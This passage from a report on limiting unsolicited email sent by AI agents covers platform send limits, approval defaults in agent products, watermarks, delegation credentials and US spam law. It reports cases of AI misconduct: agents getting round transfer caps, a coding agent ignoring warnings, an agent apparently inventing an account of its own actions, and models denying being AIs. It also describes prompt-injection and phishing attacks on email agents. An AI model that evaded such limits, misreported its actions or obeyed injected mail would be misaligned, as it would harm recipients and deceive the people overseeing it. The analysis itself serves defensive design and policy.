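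The platform would also have to decide which email gets through. If it always sent the first one, agents would gain by writing quickly instead of writing something the recipient might want. It would need to know which addresses belong to the same person, or an agent could email someone's private address after another agent had emailed their work address.

A do-not-contact list protects people who have asked agents to stop. Razzlo promised Jay "no follow-up spam", but that promise didn't cover the other agents on iLands. The platform-wide unsubscribe link applies to every agent, but only after the recipient has received at least one email. Opt-outs can also increase the number of emails everyone else gets. If half of the 1,000 recipients opt out and the agents send the same total number of emails to the rest, each of the remaining 500 will get 54 emails a week instead of 27.

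Several platforms could share one opt-out list, so that people would need to opt out only once. But a list of working email addresses is valuable to spammers, which was one reason the FTC advised against a national do-not-email registry in 2004. Platforms could instead share and compare scrambled versions of the addresses, although a spammer with access to the list could still use it to test guesses.

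Most lists also cover only one channel. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* describes how a project whose agents send sales emails turned its promise to stop on request into a software check. The check blocks only email, so on other channels the agents have to read the rule and remember to follow it. This gap matters on iLands, where 5,210 agents had been active on X by October.

A duplicate check compares a new message with those that other agents have already sent to the same person. Comparing the wording would catch few duplicates, because each agent writes its own email. The check would have to recognise that two differently worded emails both ask Sebo to pay for research. If it sorted the 27 weekly emails into five kinds and let through one of each, the recipient would get five. But agents can think of many different services, as 404 Media's list shows, and each new one would count as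 a new kind of email.

The table compares these controls for 1,000 popular recipients, assuming each agent sends one email a week and does not look for recipients elsewhere.

| Control | Emails per recipient per week, 27,000 agents | With 77,500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sending limit only | 27 | 78 |
| Opt-out list used by half the recipients | 0 or 54 | 0 or 155 |
| Duplicate check that finds five kinds of email | 5 | 5 |
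| Recipient limit of one a week | 1 | 1 |

The recipient limit does best of the four, and only it guarantees a number in advance. Agents may still look for ways around it. PawLogic reports that when iLands capped how many tokens an agent could transfer in a day, a group of agents that supported others close to dormancy began recording IOUs and settling them later. Similarly, an agent that has reached its email limit could turn to X.

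Nylas also suggests giving agents a list of approved recipients, but concedes that this doesn't suit sales agents that have to write to strangers. For those agents, it recommends a cap on volume, human approval and a check for unusual activity towards any one recipient.

All of these controls work only within a single platform. If ten platforms each allow one email a week per recipient, a popular recipient can get ten a week. Google handles mail from all of them and could apply a single limit to its users' inboxes, but it would first have to know which emails came from agents.

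### An agent with its own mail server

Tenner, the agent that had 24 hours to bring its wallet to $10, sent its mail from its own server rather than through a platform. It told Schneier that it had set up the server and an email address without buying a domain or giving a card or phone number. Receiving servers, including those of Google and Proton Mail, accepted six of its seven messages. A smaller provider refused the other because Tenner's server lacked a directory record that only the owner of its network address could create.

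Seven messages is a very small sample, and the figures come from the agent itself. Most mail providers rejected messages from the server of a second agent, whose email Schneier published alongside Tenner's, so it sent them through another service. Reputation checks evidently still stop some agents that run their own servers, but the outcome depends partly on the network address and on how strict each provider is.

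Tenner also wrote that identity checks had not stopped it once in twenty hours. CAPTCHAs, the poor reputation of its network address, restrictions on new accounts and slow payment services stopped it first. It complained that websites block agents whether or not they declare themselves, so agents have no reason to be honest. The complaint about incentives is fair, though some websites don't want automated accounts of either kind. The second agent had found examples on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of 257 forums that required an application to join, eight had put an instruction in the form to catch AI applicants. The agent said it had not applied to any of them.

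Neither agent asked Schneier for money, and both said they were AIs. But no platform could count Tenner's messages, compare them with other agents' messages, or check them against a do-not-contact list. If many agents ran their own servers, each would in effect be a separate platform, and a limit of one email per platform would again allow one email from every agent.

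## 2025 and 2026: permissions, instructions and human approval in agent products

Most people will use an agent from a large company rather than set up a mail server for one, and that company decides what happens when the agent is about to email somebody. The company can train or instruct the model not to send the message, give the agent no technical means of sending it, or make the agent wait until a person approves it.

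Decisions about agents' permissions, instructions and human approval now affect many people. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and its chief executive said six weeks later that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September.

### Training and instructions

OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025. Futurism quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, but training did not guarantee that it would. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had also trained Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, to ask permission before tasks with real-world consequences and to refuse high-risk ones such as banking.

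An agent trained to ask for confirmation sometimes fails to ask. In OpenAI's tests on 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that should ask before sending each of 300 emails would send about 24 of them without asking.

Instructions can cover situations that nobody trained the model for. The AI Village's agents seem to have followed their instruction not to email strangers, but other agents have ignored equally plain instructions. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit disregarded 11 warnings written in capital letters.

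Small changes in the wording of instructions can also have large effects. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing when its instructions were to put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. Litvak tested how agents treat incoming mail, so the figures don't apply to sending messages. But an operator who tells an agent to be quick and helpful may be making it less cautious without knowing it.

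Training can also teach a model to refuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 openly malicious tasks, some involving fraud or harassment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of them, GPT-4o 49% and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. Newer models may well refuse more. But there seems to be no public test of whether models refuse to send honest but unwanted messages.

Whether a model admits to being an AI also depends on its instructions. In the romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, models from all the major vendors denied being AIs. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep told 16 open models to play professionals and then asked where their expertise came from. At the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AIs about 31% of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon did so less than 4% of the time.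 If an operator gives an agent a human name and a job title, the agent may therefore pose as a person even without being told to.

The companies' usage policies make the customer responsible for following their rules on spam and impersonation. OpenAI and Google prohibit spam and deceptive impersonation, and Anthropic also prohibits using its models to convince people they are talking to a human. None of the three says how many unsolicited messages count as spam. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, as OpenAI did with AkiraBot's, but by then the messages have gone out.

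### Permissions

A permission, unlike an instruction, is a technical limit on what the agent's tools can do, and it holds even if the model ignores or misunderstands its instructions. A dispute over Muse shows the difference. In September 2026 a journalist reported that Muse had read his private messages without his consent, which Meta denied. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes writing a small program that tried to read the same message database on his own Mac. The operating system blocked the program. When he tried to reach the database through a second program, the operating system asked him to confirm the access.

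Reece concludes that Muse made up the explanation it gave the journalist of how it knew what it knew. An agent's account of what it has sent, or why, is no more reliable, so a log kept by separate software is better evidence.

The simplest permission for email lets an agent write drafts but not send them, which is how Anthropic's connection between Claude and Gmail worked in early 2026. Inbox Zero, an email assistant, asks for permission to read and organise mail and create drafts. Its chat assistant asks for confirmation before sending a message or creating an automation that can contact outsiders. The check on automations is important because a person who approves one may be approving every message it will send.

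A draft-only permission limits only one tool, though, and an agent may have others. An agent with a browser could send mail through the Gmail website, as the one that wrote to Rob Pike did, or open a new account elsewhere.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta tries to close this gap. Each user's Muse agent runs in an isolated compartment of a rented cloud computer and never sees the user's real passwords. A separate program, the Sentinel, handles all the agent's contact with the outside world, and the agent can't override it. A program in that position could stop an agent from opening new email accounts, as long as it detected the sign-up page. But it can't determine from the traffic whether a stranger will welcome a message.

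Other permissions limit who may receive mail. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* explains how a customer can set the mail service itself to block recipients. If an agent may write only to people its user already corresponds with, it can't send unsolicited mail to strangers. This rule would also stop the agent from asking a plumber for a quote or applying for a job, so a general-purpose assistant can't have it as a fixed setting.

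Users can also limit what the agent reads. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes giving the agent its own address, so that the user can send it particular messages without letting it read the whole inbox.

### What the products do by default

By late 2026 the large companies had mostly settled on the same default, which is to ask before sending.

| Product | When the agent is about to send an email | Who can loosen or tighten this |
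|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | Depends on what the user has let the dot do alone; a separate check runs before it acts | The user |
| ChatGPT with connected apps, in workplaces | Asks before actions with real outside effects | The administrator |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Asks | The agent's author |
| Meta's Muse | Asks | The user sets each app's level of access |
| Anthropic's Claude, connected to Gmail (early 2026) | Writes a draft only | The user can send the draft |
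| Google's agent in the Chrome browser | Tries to ask, or leaves the last step to the user | – |
| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | Asks, if the recipient is outside the organisation | The administrator |

OpenAI's dots leave the most decisions to the user. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), people give their dots goals, define what the dots may do on their own, and can add "Custom Rules". A dot also looks for useful work without being asked. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, notes that it does this with tools that can read but not write. In one of OpenAI's examples, a tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved it.

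In ordinary ChatGPT, the default setting for workplaces is "Important actions", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes from June 2026. Under this setting, ChatGPT can read freely but asks before doing anything that could have a meaningful outside effect, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review.

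OpenAI gives individuals more freedom than employees to turn off approval requests. The four permission levels range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Users normally can't choose "Allow all actions" for their whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a single app. The approval card may also offer personal users an "Always allow" button, so someone tired of answering requests can stop them with one click. OpenAI doesn't offer that button to members of managed workplaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

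OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents built and shared by employees need human approval by default for actions that change something. The agent's author can alter that default, so a colleague who later uses the agent may not have decided what it can do without approval.

Microsoft's control is unusual in treating external email separately. KBY Technologies' *MC1583195* reports that administrators will be able to set external email from Copilot Cowork to "Allow", "Require approval" or "Restrict", with general release due from mid-December 2026. Under "Allow", the default, users still have to confirm each external email. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar rule for the French company's agent, which stops before sending anything through Gmail or Outlook.

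These defaults would have stopped the agent that wrote to Pike until somebody clicked "Allow". They don't restrain agents like MJ Rathbun, which its operator assembled from free software and told not to ask for approval. They also don't limit the total number of messages. If each of Muse's 10 million users approved one email to a stranger every month, strangers would get 10 million emails a month.

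### What approval is worth

Digital Applied argues that an agent should ask for approval mainly when nobody can undo its action. By that test, every email to a stranger needs approval, because the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it. But people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

The best evidence comes from other kinds of warning. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked past 70.2% of the Chrome browser's warnings about a website's security certificate, but ignored at most about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings were usually false alarms, and people had presumably learned that. Users learn to see an agent's requests the same way if it asks about every trivial action. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in which attention to a repeated warning began to fall after two or three exposures.

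Anthropic has published approval figures for agents, though for programming and not for email. In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. It had found earlier that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The 93% rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable. Measuring carelessness would require planting known errors in the requests and counting how many users approved, and no public study appears to have done this with agents' emails.

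Experiments on visual search suggest what such a study might find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If reviewing email is similar, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves and makes fewer of them.

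Suppose an agent is going to send 100 people a first email and two follow-ups each, for a total of 300 messages. A person needs a minute to read a message and decide whether to approve it. If they approve the whole campaign at once, they need another ten minutes to look over the plan and the recipient list. The table uses the wage from the first section, $34.55 an hour, for that person's time.

| What the person approves | Time | Messages that nobody reads first | Cost per message sent |
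|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 5 hours | 0 | 58 cents |
| Every new recipient, with the first message | 1 hour 40 minutes | 200 | 19 cents |
| The campaign, with ten sample messages | 20 minutes | 290 | 4 cents |

A reviewer can notice within a minute that a message is rude or is addressed to the wrong person, but checking its facts takes longer. At five minutes a message, the full review would take 25 hours. The quick approvals at the Acutus news site suggest that some reviewers won't spend even a minute.

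Suppose that 15 of the 300 messages contain a serious error. A reviewer who misses 7% of errors lets one through, and a reviewer who misses 30% lets through four or five. Someone who reads only ten of the messages has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 15. Sampling works much better when errors are common. Most of the AI Village's emails to charities and journalists contained false statements, so a sample of ten would almost certainly have included one, though to recognize it the reader would still have had to know that Heifer International had turned the tool down.

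For unsolicited mail, having a person approve each new recipient seems to be the best compromise. The person focuses on whether to write to a stranger at all, which is the decision that matters most to the stranger. Compared with approving every message, this saves less time when most messages go to new recipients, as the iLands emails did, and none when all of them do.

Requiring approval also adds a cost to each message, as the attention bond does. A minute of review costs 58 cents, but an agent's letter earned only 45 cents in the first section's example, so an operator who spent a minute reading each letter would lose money. Commercial operators therefore have a strong reason to approve whole campaigns at once or to approve letters without reading them.

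Finally, approval doesn't protect recipients from messages the operator wants to send, because the operator is the one approving them. AkiraBot's owner would no doubt have approved all 80,000 advertisements. Approval can still help operators catch an agent doing something they don't want.

### When incoming mail misleads the agent

An agent that handles email also reads emails from strangers. Its language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in an email, a method known as prompt injection. The agent may then forward private files or write to the user's contacts from the user's real address.

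Models have become harder to mislead. When Anthropic tested Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In a different test that November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it said was still a meaningful risk. An attacker can send thousands of emails for a few dollars, so even a 1% success rate would produce many victims. Meta built Muse on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and Sheasha writes that Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

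Some attacks need no hidden instructions. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes four phishing simulations on Pinchy, an email agent that Varonis built on OpenClaw and connected to a Gmail inbox full of fake company data. Pinchy recognised a fake gift-card link and a malicious app. But when an attacker posed as a colleague, it sent out passwords for cloud services and a file on 247 customers, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*. Four tests of one agent are little evidence of how often this would happen, but they show that an agent can be good at spotting suspicious links and still not check who is asking.

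Telling the agent what to check helps only until attackers adapt. Litvak found that models did best when told to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the email's links. The best version of this instruction caught 93.7% of phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. Litvak then tested phishing in which the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender's address and the links, and some of these instructions caught only about half as much. In 98% of the failures where the models explained themselves, they had followed their instructions correctly and cited the matching domains as a reason to trust the email. The test also understates how much legitimate mail would be blocked in real inboxes, where matching domains are less common than in the test's legitimate emails, 98.4% of which had them.

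Since neither training nor instructions can rule out such mistakes, permissions have to limit the damage. In October 2025, Meta suggested that an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An email assistant with full access has all three, as did Pinchy, which nobody was watching. A dot loses the third when it works in the background, because its tools are then read-only.

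Vague instructions make an agent easier to manipulate because they leave it to decide which requests from strangers to carry out. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything".

Limiting an agent to known contacts protects strangers but not the contacts themselves. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated an email that made an AI assistant pass the same malicious text on to other people, whose assistants could then do likewise. If each misled agent writes to *k* contacts, a share *q* of them have agents that act on mail, and a share *p* of those agents fall for it, each misled agent produces on average

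*k* × *q* × *p*

more, and the message keeps spreading if that number is above one. With 20 contacts, half of them using agents, an 11% success rate gives 1.1 and a 1% rate gives 0.1. A cap on how many people an agent can write to at once would therefore help even if all of them were old friends.

After the Pinchy test, OffSeq's *OpenClaw AI agent found falling for phishing attacks, spills user data* recommended requiring human approval before agents email new external recipients. This would probably have stopped the customer file from being sent, if the person approving had checked the address. It would not help if an attacker sent the request from a colleague's compromised account. The user would then see a familiar name, a plausible task and an "Allow" button, and would have to work out whether the colleague had really asked, which Pinchy could not do.

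## 2024 to 2026: showing which agent sent a message, and for whom

Someone who gets an unexpected email may want to know whether the domain it names really sent it, whether an AI wrote it, which agent sent it, and which person or firm that agent was acting for. Sender authentication (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) can settle only the first of these questions. The thank-you note to Rob Pike left some of the others unanswered.

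| What a recipient may want to know | What could show it | What the email to Pike offered |
|---|---|---|
| Did this domain send it? | Sender authentication | Google's servers did send it |
| Did an AI write it? | A notice, a watermark or a detector | A notice |
| Which agent sent it? | An agent identifier | The signature "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of a model with many users |
| Who stands behind the agent? | A delegation credential | The signature, which led some people to blame Anthropic instead of Sage |

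### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several good candidates for the next one. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), software divides the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list before each token, and makes the green tokens somewhat likelier. Anyone who can reproduce the divisions can count the green tokens afterwards. If the two lists are the same size, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector computes

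*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

A threshold of 4 gives about three false alarms per 100,000 texts. Suppose the watermark makes 65% of tokens green. A 200-token email then has 130 green tokens and scores 4.2, which is above the threshold. An 80-token email with the same share scores only 2.7. Rewording half of the 200-token email lowers its green count to about 115 and its score to 2.1. At 65%, an email needs at least 178 tokens, or roughly 130 words, to reach the threshold. Predictable text needs more, because the model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from.

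Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It chooses each word through a knockout tournament among candidates, using a secret key and the preceding words. With the key, a detector can give each word a score that averages one half in ordinary text and more in watermarked text. Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, so it cannot show who sent a message.

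By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. On six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings. The detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Journalists may therefore be able to check a pitch from an agent, but a software maintainer or a shop owner probably can't. Anthropic's examples don't include mailbox providers, which could check everyone's mail.

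Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a watermark is there. For *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Desyatirikov repeatedly asked Claude models to pick one of four fruits after a number, to see whether the number's last digit consistently shifted the choice. Ten early versions of the test found no such shift in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. In a redesigned test, the share of answers naming the fruit it chose most often varied by 57 percentage points between digits, compared with 7 and 12 points in two models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Anthropic later listed both of the other models as watermarked. On the same prompts, the variation in one then rose from 12 points to 47, but the other showed no such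 change. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation for the shifts, but only Anthropic's detector could settle the question.

Rewording is a bigger problem because it can remove the watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, which detected only 20% of its own watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. Rewording removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts that the system had detected. Those rates may not apply to Anthropic's system, which has its own settings, but Anthropic also says that a complete rewrite removes the mark. An operator who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

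### Signed files and detectors

C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use, attaches a signed note to a file saying what produced it. Claude adds these notes to images and some other files, and anyone can check them with a free tool. Such a note could have shown that an invented publicist's portrait was AI-generated, but taking a screenshot of the image or saving it in another format can remove the note. A missing note therefore doesn't show whether AI made a file, and a text-only email has no file to attach one to. The EU's voluntary code on marking AI content calls for companies to combine signed notes with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

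Detectors look for habits of style, so they need no key or note. They have become very accurate on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested language models and commercial detectors on more than 36,000 documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

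Many emails from agents are much shorter than 751 words. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that an earlier version of Pangram worked best on full sentences and more than 100 words, and treats its results for short social media posts with caution. Text that a person wrote and an AI then revised is also harder to detect. The best models that Desai and colleagues tested recognised about 80% of it, partly because some of the edits changed only 2% of the words. Counting doubtful verdicts as AI catches more of these texts but also falsely accuses more people. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the false-alarm rate of the detector GPTZero rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

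At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, checking a 150-word email costs 7.5 cents, more than the five cents it costs an agent to write and send one in the first section's example. A mailbox provider could probably negotiate a lower price.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not distinguish a letter that a student had ChatGPT rewrite from one that an agent sent unprompted to forty professors. Detectors can sometimes identify the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 did so correctly for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But thousands of agents with unrelated operators run on the same model, so identifying the company doesn't show which agent sent a message, or for whom.

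For now, a number that identifies the agent has to be sent alongside the text, although a watermark could in principle carry it. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested watermarks that carry 32 bits, enough to identify about 4.3 billion agents. None of the schemes could recover the whole number once an editor had changed 10% of the words. An identifier is useless unless every bit is right, and even if each bit were right 95% of the time, all 32 would be right only 19% of the time.

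### Identifiers and delegation

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that companies running agents attach identifiers to some of what the agents produce. An identifier might show only that an agent was involved, or it might link an action to a particular agent, its user and the companies behind it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) compares such identifiers to those of individual aircraft, because after an accident it is more useful to know which Boeing 747 was involved than to know only that the plane was a 747. Chan considers identifiers most warranted where an AI contacts real people or handles money.

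*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each entry lists the agent's name and type, its model and version, its human operator, and its published work. With a similar registry for email, a recipient could report one agent without blocking every other agent on the same platform. But anyone can copy an agent's identifier into a message, so the recipient would also need proof that the message came from that agent.

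Authenticated delegation would supply this proof. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines it as a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Suppose a café owner called Maria wants quotes for a new oven:

1. Maria signs in with a provider that has checked her identity, and the provider confirms that a particular agent belongs to her account.
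2. She signs an authorisation that lets the agent email up to five suppliers by Friday and ask for prices, but not buy anything.
3. Her agent hands one of the suppliers to a second agent that specialises in writing emails. It passes on a narrower authorisation, for one email to that supplier.
4. The second agent signs the email and attaches both authorisations.
5. The supplier's mail server checks the signatures, the deadline and the recipient, and whether Maria has withdrawn her permission. The supplier then sees that an AI agent is writing for Maria's café.

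Cryptography can ensure that each authorisation in such a chain grants no more than the one before it, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). But each supplier sees only its own email and can't tell whether the agent has kept to five, so the service that sends the mail has to count. Software can easily check a number, a date or a list of addresses, whereas deciding whether an email is about ovens takes judgement. If Maria had authorised her agent to "promote the café", almost any email would be allowed.

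The AI Village's emails could all have carried valid credentials, since Sage had given the agents their accounts and their goal. Pike would have known from the credentials whom to complain to, but they would not have stopped the email. Credentials would help more against the scammer who posed as David Epstein, if authors came to expect one from anyone claiming to be Epstein or his agent.

Delegation credentials are more developed in shopping than in email. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed permission to the contents of a purchase, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify an agent. A shop can refuse an order without valid permission. No major mailbox provider appears to check delegation credentials on ordinary email.

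### Signed requests and proof of personhood

When software visits a website, it usually sends a short description of itself, which any program can copy. A signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a standard that internet engineers began drafting in 2025, lets an agent's provider sign each request the agent makes. The website looks up the provider's public key and checks the signature, much as a mail server checks DKIM. The signature shows which provider's agent is visiting, but not necessarily which user sent it.

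The proof reaches only the website. If an agent types an email into the Gmail page, as the one that wrote to Pike did, Google would know from a signed request that an agent was using the page, but the recipient would see an ordinary email. Google could label the email as coming from an agent, or limit how many emails a person receives from agents. Google would learn nothing from these signatures about agents that don't sign their requests.

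Personhood credentials verify people rather than agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that a trusted body, such as a government, give each person no more than one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name. They would have a different pseudonym on each site, so that the sites could not compare records.

A person could also vouch for an agent in this way. On Moltbook, the average owner had about 88 agents. If a site like that required each agent to show its owner's pseudonym, it could set one limit for all of a person's agents without knowing who the person was. This would work only if issuers reliably refused to give anyone a second credential and owners didn't rent theirs out.

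### What agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most recent broad survey of agent products. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable description and network addresses, so that websites can recognise them | 7 |
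| Describe themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Support watermarks or signed notes on the media they generate | 3 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 (ChatGPT agent) |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose that they are AI even though no document says so. Business platforms often leave disclosure to the customer, so two agents built on the same platform may behave differently. The watermark figure is out of date because the survey predates the EU's marking rules, which took effect in August 2026. Almost all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so watermarks from these three companies would cover most of the products surveyed. But each company would use its own key, so a recipient would need access to three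 detectors.

Companies also disagree about whether an agent should identify itself. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that its assistants fetch pages for users just as a human assistant would. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The maker of Browser Use, another product, advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots.

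### Anonymity, gatekeepers and people who don't enrol

Many people have good reasons to write anonymously, such as a nurse telling a journalist about an unsafe hospital. If mail without a credential went to the spam folder, the journalist might never see the nurse's message. Supporters of personhood credentials say the nurse could prove that a real person sent the message and still stay anonymous. That works only if the issuer cannot link the credential's use to the nurse.

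A message's text may also reveal who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 used only the text to identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews of conference papers. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Having an AI rewrite the text only partly hides the writer's identity. But these models recognise people whose writing they have seen a lot of. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of none of 91 stories by people whose work was unfamiliar to it, so someone who has published little would probably be safe from this method.

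The companies that issue or check credentials could also become gatekeepers. If Google and Microsoft accepted only agents from a few approved providers, someone who built an agent from free software might be unable to reach most inboxes, however carefully they used it. One answer is to let anybody publish a key on their own domain, as DKIM does. But scammers could publish keys too, and keep moving to new domains as they do now. Making identities expensive or hard to obtain would solve that problem but bring back the gatekeepers. Several competing issuers would help, though mailbox providers would still decide which of them to trust.

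Scammers can also choose not to enrol. AkiraBot's owner, who kept changing web addresses to avoid blocks, would have had no reason to sign anything. The usual reply is that a missing credential will look suspicious, which is true only once nearly every honest sender has one. Suppose a mailbox provider handles 1,000 emails from agents, and 100 of them are fraudulent and carry no credential. If half of the honest emails carry one, 18% of the emails without a credential are fraudulent. If 95% of the honest emails carry one, the share rises to 69%.

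People who send email have no agent credential either. Adding 900 honest emails written by people brings the fraudulent share of emails without a credential back down to about 10%, even with 95% of honest agents enrolled. For a missing credential to be a useful sign of fraud, people would have to carry proof of personhood, which would move much of the burden from agents to everyone else. Enrolment seems easier to justify if it gives agents a privilege, such as being allowed to send more mail, while the provider treats other senders as it does now. Fraudsters might then find it worthwhile to enrol, however.

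### Posing as a legitimate agent

Once people and software trust an agent's credentials, criminals have a reason to steal them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warned that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, the codes its agents used to prove who they were. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that anyone with a valid token could have posted as the agent it belonged to. An account could therefore belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, or a person pretending to be an agent. Moltbook later fixed the flaw.

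An attacker may not need to steal anything if somebody approves a malicious agent. Microsoft's identity system for organisations, Entra, gives each AI agent its own identity and names an employee responsible for it. Organisations create these identities from templates called blueprints. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) described how an outsider could abuse this system by preparing a blueprint and sending an employee a link to Microsoft's genuine approval page. If the employee agrees, the outsider can create agents inside the organisation that inherit the permissions granted to the blueprint.

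Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, reports that a single approval could allow up to 250 agent identities. An ordinary employee can pass on only their own access, but an administrator can approve access for the whole organisation. In Proofpoint's tests, the permissions that agents inherited from users did not appear in Microsoft's management tools. Proofpoint carried out the attack only as an experiment, which demonstrated access to information about users and groups but not the sending of messages. It found no evidence that criminals had used the attack. If such an agent also had permission to send email, checking its identity would not expose it, because the identity would be genuine.

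Criminals already do something similar with ordinary apps. Proofpoint has seen email campaigns that impersonated more than 50 apps, and attackers could use some of the accounts they take over this way to send more phishing. Proofpoint advises organisations to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the permissions they request, and watch for unexpected agents.

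## Who answers in law for an agent's message, as of December 2026

A recipient who learns who runs an agent can complain to that person, but can go further only if the message broke a law. In the United States, a business may email a stranger as long as it is honest about certain things and lets the stranger opt out. In the EU, the UK and Canada, it often needs consent first. Legislators wrote all these laws before a program could choose on its own to write to a stranger, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to agents.

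### The CAN-SPAM Act

The main US law on unsolicited email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. As codified in the United States Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), it covers email whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The FTC, which enforces the Act, notes that it is not limited to bulk mail and makes no exception for mail between businesses.

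Many agents' emails mix something useful with a sales pitch. Leo Ashford, the iLands agent that found a mistake on Ernie Smith's website, used the subject line "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)". The agents that wrote to Smith wanted around $25 for their research, according to Tedium. Under an FTC rule, a mixed email is commercial if a reasonable reader would expect an advertisement from the subject line, or would conclude from the body that its main purpose is to sell something. Ashford's subject line does not sound like an advertisement, but the correction led up to an offer of paid work, so the email is probably commercial.

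A commercial email has to meet five main conditions:

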